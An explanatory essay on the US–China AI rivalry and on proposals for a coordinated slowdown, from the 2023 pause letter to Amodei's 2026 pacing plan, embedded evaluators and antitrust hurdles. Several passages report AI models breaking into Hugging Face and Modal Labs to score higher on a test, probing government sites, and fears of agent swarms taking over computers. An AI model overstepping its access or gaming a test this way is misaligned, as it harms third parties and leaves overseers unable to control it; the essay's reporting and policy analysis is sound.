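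There is also direct evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, though all of it fits equally well with China wanting a strong AI industry. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In early 2025 Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry, and the authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

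### The rivalry in late 2026

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers thought it was one reason among several.

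Distillation helps a follower stay close but not take the lead, because it needs a stronger model to copy. The accusation is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies compete hard, but not that they are about to win. It also weakens the case for the United States to race ahead. Lawfare published an argument that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, who quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer what the leader has learned. An American company that spends billions of dollars on a more capable model also gives its rivals a better model to learn from.

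In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict sending certain models abroad for others to run, but not access through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It exempts technology that developers have already published openly. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a superpower race is under way, partly because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The draft is a step toward such controls, but a government racing for a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its companies keep publishing their best models openly.

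The following month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay partly undermines ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke's case, which relied on Chinese advisers believing that AGI was far off. Someone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously may want to prevent it or to be the first to control it. But the essay also improves the prospects for an agreement, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models rivals hold back only if they believe in the danger.

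On the evidence so far, Chinese companies are competing to stay near the frontier with the state's help. There is no public evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence first.

### How talk of a race can start one

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side has reason to race only if it expects the other to. Some people instead treat the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does. The paper's argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about surviving. A race would then risk both war between the great powers and loss of control over the superintelligence, so both sides are better off if neither races.

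Some invented payoffs show how much then depends on expectations:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 3 |

If a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is racing, it expects a payoff of 6 from holding back and 5.4 from racing, so it holds back. If speeches and advertisements raise its estimate to 60 percent, it expects 4 from holding back and 4.6 from racing, so it races. The rival sees this and races too. Each then gets 3 instead of the 10 it would have received if both had held back, and each can claim that it was right about the other.

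There is some evidence that American efforts to stay ahead in AI have made it harder to argue for safety in China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, but also supported continued chip controls and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Analysts quoted in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed his safety concerns as a way to preserve American dominance. State media might have said this anyway, but the chip controls made the accusation easy.

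American talk of a race did not create the rivalry, because China published its 2017 plan before most of that talk began. No study has measured how much difference the talk made, and nobody can observe how China would have acted without it.

### What a safety plan loses by each mistake

The White House accord of September 2026 shows how leaving out a rival weakens a safety plan. Six American companies agreed to outside evaluators, but no Chinese company signed. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new American model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the company blocks that use. If the best downloadable models remain about four months behind, people may soon be able to get a Chinese model with a similar ability and no such block. Global Times cites a report in which Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, so many people already know where to find them.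 The American block would still delay access by about four months, but planners will use that time to prepare, or to persuade Chinese developers to adopt the same block, only if they expect the rival.

Theft could shorten the American lead. Aschenbrenner warned that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the finished model, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. If a laboratory ignores foreign spies, its system may end up being run by people who are careless about safety.

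The opposite mistake, treating China as a competitor with no rules, helped to justify the end of an American safety rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Sacks then said DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right, because the order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". R1 came out that same day, so it cannot have been the reason Trump revoked the order. China was a real competitor, but since August 2023 it had required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering AI models to the public. Chinese officials were mostly worried about political content.

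Opponents of state laws have used the same argument. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons. In 2025, advertisements for a ban on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both parties in Washington insist regulation must not make America lose the race.

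These arguments seldom include an estimate of how much of the lead a given rule would use up. A week of extra testing before each release would take about 3 percent of a seven-month lead, or 6 percent of a four-month one, and reporting the results would take almost no time. Such rules are worth having whether or not China is racing. A year-long halt by American companies alone would use up the whole lead, so the case for one depends heavily on what China would do in the meantime.

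## Calls for a common slowdown in 2023 and 2026

If a developer or country that stops alone loses its lead, the obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together. Prominent people have proposed this twice, in an open letter in March 2023 and in an essay published by Dario Amodei on 12 September 2026. Both proposals rest on the assumption that developers will not hold back for long while their rivals go ahead.

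### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

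More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Jaan Tallinn, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter of March 2023, blamed an "out-of-control race" and therefore asked all labs for a joint, immediate pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power it had used, so a rival could not tell when its own model would pass that limit. Because GPT-4 was the leading model, OpenAI would have had to stop immediately, while Google and Anthropic could have gone on training until they caught up. That gave OpenAI, whose agreement mattered most, the strongest reason to refuse.

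None of the leading developers announced a pause. Over the next six months they did the following:

- **OpenAI:** Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.
- **Google:** It merged its two main AI laboratories in April and announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4.
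- **Anthropic:** It released Claude 2 in July. In April, TechCrunch had reported that it was pitching investors a future model ten times as capable as the best of the day.
- **Elon Musk:** He launched xAI in July, having registered the company shortly before the letter came out.

Google was training Gemini during the proposed six-month pause, but nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in that time. Anyone judging only by public products could have concluded that developers had paused. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it.

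### Would a pause have backfired?

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too little, and called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the social effects of language models thought the letter distracted from harms that were already happening. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, objected to slowing down work that could do a great deal of good.

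The most developed case against a pause was *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a September 2023 essay by Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source group EleutherAI. She opposed a moratorium imposed by governments, which could last much longer than six months, and expected it to do harm in three ways. Alignment researchers would lose the strong new models they need to test their ideas. Unused chips and methods would accumulate, and the jump when the pause ended would make a fast takeoff more likely. Research would also move into secrecy, or to countries with looser rules.

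A jump matters more after a longer pause. The computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly fourfold a year. If companies could make up all the lost growth at once, it would about double after a six-month pause and increase about a thousandfold after a five-year pause. But companies that could not train larger models would buy fewer chips, which would make the jump smaller. Belrose's point about other countries applies even to a short pause, because six months would have used up most of the American lead if China had not joined.

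In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This resembles Belrose's first objection, but Amodei now draws the opposite conclusion from it, because he thinks current models are dangerous enough to learn from, which makes extra time valuable.

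### From June to September 2026

Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic revived the idea in June, calling for a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow or temporarily pause frontier work together (Quartz, 2026). The same month, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of advanced models, including tests for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the company might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the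 chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, a smaller request than the 2023 letter made.

OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning on its own. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, neither of which concerns a competitor: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. But the pause did not keep OpenAI out of the market. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra and was turning away new customers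 for its most expensive subscription because it was short of computing power.

By then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

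### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

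He wants to slow the rate at which models become more capable, without stopping training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

| Step | Who would act | What depends on government |
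|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Each frontier company, with Anthropic starting alone | A requirement that all the others follow |
| **Democratic coordination** | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Legal permission for some kinds of agreement |
| **Global coordination** | Democratic governments, with authoritarian ones | All of it |

The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would show rivals whether a company was keeping its word. They would have desks, badges and laptops inside the company, check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

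Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. A large cut in the overall rate of development would be the hardest. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

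### How rivals and governments answered

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. Musk also responded favourably. In 2023 he had signed the letter and then launched a competitor. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Google's AI leaders also agreed within a day.

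President Trump pushed back because his administration wanted to stay ahead of China with few rules. On 29 September he brought the companies to the White House to sign the accord on safety, which he called "morally binding". Basu summarises its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The one-page accord refers only vaguely to future laws. At the event, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". The accord adopts something close to his embedded evaluators, which companies could have introduced without the president's involvement, but leaves out the legal support that only a government can give.

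The Chinese analysts in Global Times dismissed Amodei's motives, but a Fudan University page on Anthropic's earlier proposal is more measured. It describes Anthropic's evidence that the tasks models could handle had grown from four minutes long in March 2024 to 12 hours, and notes that the proposed pause came with "strict limitations". Neither is an official response from the Chinese government.

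### What happened by December

OpenAI paused again before the accord was signed, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Since the pause, OpenAI has run frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

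These pauses are evidence against the view that no company will stop unless its rivals do. But they were short. Eleven days is less than a quarter of the 1.6 months by which OpenAI trailed Google at the end of 2025, so a company can take such a pause much more easily than one lasting the year or two Amodei has in mind. Both pauses also followed accidents at OpenAI, which gave it reasons to stop that its rivals did not have.

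Anthropic and OpenAI brought in evaluators quickly. Anthropic had begun working with some by November, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in its pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help after an accident but does not slow AI development. Amodei (2026) welcomed the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

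Congress has not passed a law on the pace of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Amodei's November essay outlines a milder law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and other measures to control the pace of frontier development.

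There is also no sign yet of slower progress. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 41 percent of a set of real freelance projects, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but nobody can measure that.

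### Competition law and share offerings

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a promise between OpenAI and Google to delay their next models would look much like such an agreement. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings.

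The 2023 letter did not mention this antitrust problem, though a government moratorium would have avoided it. Amodei does mention it, and asks the government for help. The Defense Production Act provides a precedent, since it lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. Altman answered that OpenAI could start on safety without an exemption. That is true of evaluators and monitoring, but probably not of a joint limit on the speed of development.

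Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the market's reaction gives both companies a strong incentive not to slow down. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. It may preserve each company's position relative to the others, but investors who pay for rapid growth lose if the whole industry grows more slowly. His plan doesn't address this problem. Altman did address it, by postponing OpenAI's offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may be no more patient than public shareholders.

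### Developers who stay out

If some companies agree to slow down, the time they gain for safety work before others catch up equals the lead they started with, however sharply they slow. Suppose they are four months ahead of everyone else and cut their speed by half. The outsiders close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after eight months. In that time the slower companies make the progress that would have taken them four months at full speed, so they gain four months for safety work. If they instead slow to a quarter of full speed, the outsiders catch up after five and a third months, and the gain is again four months.

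This is well short of Amodei's year or two, because the measured leads over Chinese and downloadable models are between four and seven months. The example is somewhat too pessimistic, since followers who distil the leaders' models would probably slow down too. But to gain a full year, the companies would need either a longer lead or an agreement that includes China.

Amodei proposes talks with China while "holding the line" on chip exports. He also supports three bills before Congress that Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* when discussing ways to restrain China. Seeking a joint slowdown partly conflicts with restraining China, because Chinese officials have less reason to trust the offer when it comes with measures meant to hold them back. The 2023 letter included China among "all key actors" and offered it nothing in return.

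### Checking who has slowed down

The 2026 plan improves on the 2023 letter most in verification. A false rumour about Anthropic reportedly hurried ChatGPT's release. Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic could have corrected it if they had been allowed to tell the other company.

It is unclear whether they will be allowed to. OpenAI's arrangements for its pilot cover a secure workspace, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and how long evaluators must wait before publishing. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that until companies settle and publish their commitments, such audits are "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". If a company can end the arrangement at any time, its rivals get only limited assurance from it.

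*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman for a series of capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate at each one. OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, as a step towards a common measure of capability. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity captures what a model learns from predicting text, but much of the recent progress in agents has come from reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI therefore wants to use it alongside other tests. It has not yet said where the first threshold should be.

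None of this covers China. DeepSeek is unlikely to let American evaluators work in its offices, and Amodei concedes that verifying an agreement with China would be difficult. The easiest of the agreements he discusses, a ban on helping people make biological weapons, needs less checking because neither government gains much by breaking it.

### Are the leaders protecting their market?

Market leaders that ask for rules invite suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claims in its subtitle that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the standards and the speed for everyone, protected by an antitrust waiver. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom,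 but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He thinks the industry should not regulate itself even if Amodei is sincere.

The charge is stronger against some kinds of limit than others. The 2023 letter would have set a ceiling, which lets followers catch up with the leader. A common speed limit keeps the leader ahead, because everyone has to advance at the same rate. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to a ceiling, since a leader that cannot show adequate safeguards has to wait while others approach. A neutral regulator could also apply a speed limit only to developers at the frontier, so that it would not restrict Cohere.

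Amodei replies that he has asked for regulation for years despite such accusations, and that Anthropic accepted evaluators before anyone required it to. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the rules. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for either. These points make a purely selfish motive less likely, but a sincere proposal can still protect the company that makes it. Gomez objects to who writes the limits, and Amodei's call for legislation answers him only if the companies do not end up writing the law.

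Amodei argues that careful companies raise standards at others, for example when recruits turn down other employers and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster by staying ahead, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

### What expecting competition changed

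Because companies were competing, the 2023 letter asked all of them to do everything at once. That was logical, but it left no company with a first step it could safely take alone, and the fallback was a moratorium that no government was ready to impose. Amodei separated the steps one company can take alone, those that need its rivals' cooperation, and those that need China's. This helped with evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI both had within about two months. But evaluators slow a company down only a little, and no agreement yet limits how fast any two competitors may go.
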